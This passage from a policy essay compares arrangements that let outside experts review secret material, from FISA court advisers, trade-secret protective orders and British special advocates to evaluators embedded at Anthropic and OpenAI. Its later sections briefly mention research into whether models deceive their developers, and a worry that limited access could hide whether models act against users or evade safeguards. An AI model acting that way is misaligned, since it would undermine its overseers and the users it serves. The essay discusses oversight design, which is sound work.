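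Rockefeller had wanted much the same help. But an adviser reads what the government has filed, which may be incomplete. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The court had appointed no adviser in the case. An adviser might have asked sharper questions about the sources, but would have had the same incomplete applications.

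### Experts in trade-secret cases

Companies that sue each other often have to exchange secrets, and neither side's lawyers can judge a chip design or a piece of software without an engineer. American federal judges therefore issue protective orders, which specify who may see confidential material and how. The federal court for the Northern District of California, where many technology companies litigate, publishes a model order for cases that involve highly sensitive information.

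Under the model order, each side picks its own expert. The expert may not be a past or current employee of either party or of a competitor, and must sign an undertaking to obey the order. Before the expert sees the most sensitive material, the side that picked them must give the other side their name, CV and a list of their recent clients. The other side can object, but must do so within a fixed time and explain its reasons in detail. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides, and the objecting side must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for the expert's advice.

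The order also limits what the expert can take away. He may have to read source code on an offline computer in a locked room at the opposing lawyers' office, and he can print only limited portions. A government could adapt this for a biologist who needs to read a model's answer but doesn't need a copy.

These precautions sometimes fail. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, a junior lawyer on Samsung's side did not black out all the confidential material in an expert's report before sharing it, and terms of Apple's patent licences reached Samsung employees. In 2014 a judge ordered Samsung's law firm to pay Apple and Nokia, whose licence terms had also leaked, about $2 million for the costs of pursuing the matter. Although the mistake was the lawyer's, the terms were in the report only because the expert needed them. Nobody seems to have measured how often such leaks happen. Judges in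 commercial cases routinely let experts see secrets under these precautions, which suggests that they find the risk tolerable.

The model order gives the owner of the secret much less power than the NIST consortium template does. CAISI could ask developers to accept a deadline and to give reasons for a refusal, and both would matter if it had an AI model for only 30 days. It would be harder to copy the judge's role in settling disputes. A company in a lawsuit has to hand over evidence even if it dislikes the other side's expert, but a developer in a voluntary scheme could respond to an unwelcome ruling by not submitting its next model.

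### British special advocates

In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had not given Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, a proper way to challenge his detention before deportation on national security grounds. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which can hear secret evidence. A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, sees this "closed" evidence and represents the interests of the person it concerns, but that person and their ordinary lawyers may not see it. British courts have since used special advocates in other kinds of national security cases.

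The government's law officers appoint the special advocate from a list, usually after asking whom the person would prefer. She can meet him and his lawyers freely until she receives the closed evidence. After that, she may not communicate with them about the case without SIAC's permission. He can still write to her through his lawyer, but she may only acknowledge the letter. If she wants to ask him something, SIAC must first tell the government, which can object. Special advocates have seldom used this procedure, partly because it shows the government what they want to ask.

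Suppose the closed evidence places a man at a meeting in Kabul on a day when he was in hospital in Leeds. He could disprove the allegation if he knew about it, but his special advocate can't tell him the date. The House of Lords reduced this problem in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), a case about people under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts. It held that the government must tell such people enough about the allegations against them to instruct their special advocates effectively, even if the details stay secret.

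The special advocates have also found it hard to get expert help. In 2005 the House of Commons Constitutional Affairs Committee criticised their lack of resources and proposed an office to support them. The government set up a support office, and SIAC's rules changed in 2007 to let special advocates call evidence. But in 2011, in their response to a government consultation on secret evidence, the special advocates said that they still could not do so in practice. An expert on an Algerian armed group, for example, would need a clearance to read the closed material. Most people with both the knowledge and the clearance have presumably worked for the government, so a right to consult an expert is of little use unless someone has cleared independent experts in advance.

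Special advocates have still won cases. In 2004 SIAC ordered the release of a Libyan man known as M after his special advocates challenged the closed evidence, and the Court of Appeal refused to overturn the decision. In 2006 a special advocate who happened to be working on two separate cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same false passport. An advocate working on only one of them would probably have missed the inconsistency.

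### Research centres as a check on the NSA

The October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would add an independent check to the classified process for frontier models. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres to assess the government's standards for evaluating models. These centres are non-government bodies that work for federal agencies under long-term contracts. The candidates are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a MITRE security centre, a communications and computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

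Federal officials would pick the assessor, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision on each model. This arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors examine cloud computing services before federal agencies use them, although cloud companies normally hire and pay their own assessors. The research centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on developers' money and have no stake in whether a model crosses the government's threshold.

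These centres are less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already pays them. The proposal lists their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. Even so, an engineer at Lincoln Laboratory is more likely to notice a flaw in a test than the officials who wrote it.

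The proposal concedes that adding another assessor would take time and money, but argues that the centres' existing contracts and facilities make the cost manageable. Time may be the harder problem if the government has a model for only 30 days. A developer might also ask each centre to sign its own confidentiality agreement, as the NIST consortium template requires of contractors. The proposal covers only the classified process, so it offers little to a tester with a question about a virus.

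Nobody has tried the arrangement. Its main attraction is that the secret would go to people who already have clearances and handle similar material.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have brought outside assessors into their own offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

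The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early result of its wider access. It examined Anthropic's assessment of the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic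 could redact any non-public information from the review. Readers can't check redacted evidence, but METR could tell them whether anything had been removed and whether a finding depended on it.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

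The most detailed public terms are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and some of OpenAI's unpublished tests. OpenAI reviews and approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

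OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. But the committee would need its own expertise to judge a technical disagreement between Transluce and OpenAI's researchers.

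Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes some terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from having an employee's offhand remark published, but it also lets the company keep an inconvenient conversation out of a report.

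On 4 December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, as a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against their users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo's freedom to say so in public is useful. Rockefeller couldn't reveal that he had been unable to judge the surveillance programme until others had exposed it.

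The published terms don't seem to cover whether these assessors may consult colleagues outside the company. Because OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, a colleague at Transluce's office probably can't see confidential material without OpenAI's permission. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI declined, so the public could at least learn if OpenAI refused to admit a specialist.

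The assessors could also help government testers. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. If SecureBio's biologists have already tested an unreleased model, a CAISI tester who shows them one of its answers discloses much less than she would by showing it to a university scientist. She would probably still need Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the biologists were a security risk. The biologists wouldn't be fully independent, because Anthropic picked them and can decide whether to invite them back.

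### Asking a question that reveals no secret

An overseer can also ask for advice without mentioning the secret, much as Rockefeller did when he spoke to Chris Mellon before writing to Cheney. She picks the adviser, and nobody can easily stop her. The adviser sees nothing confidential and needs no clearance. Since such conversations leave few records, it's hard to know how often they have helped.

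An overseer can most safely ask for advice before the briefing, when they have no secret to give away. A surveillance lawyer could give a new committee leader a list of questions that would suit any secret programme. Which law authorises it? Has any government lawyer disagreed? Who outside the agency has read the legal opinion, and can I see it? Such a list would have been some help to Daschle. A biologist could draw up a similar list for an AI tester.

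After the briefing, the overseer has to decide which facts to leave out of her questions, and she may not know which ones matter. Suppose Rockefeller had asked a law professor in 2003 whether a president could intercept an enemy's telephone calls in wartime without court approval. The professor might have mentioned *Youngstown* and the section of FISA on declared wars, then said there was a respectable argument that he could if Congress had authorised the use of force.

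Goldsmith later reached much the same view about the interception of al-Qaeda's calls, but not about the bulk collection of internet metadata, which Rockefeller's question would not have mentioned. Even a careful and correct answer from the professor might have reassured Rockefeller about a programme that was partly unlawful.
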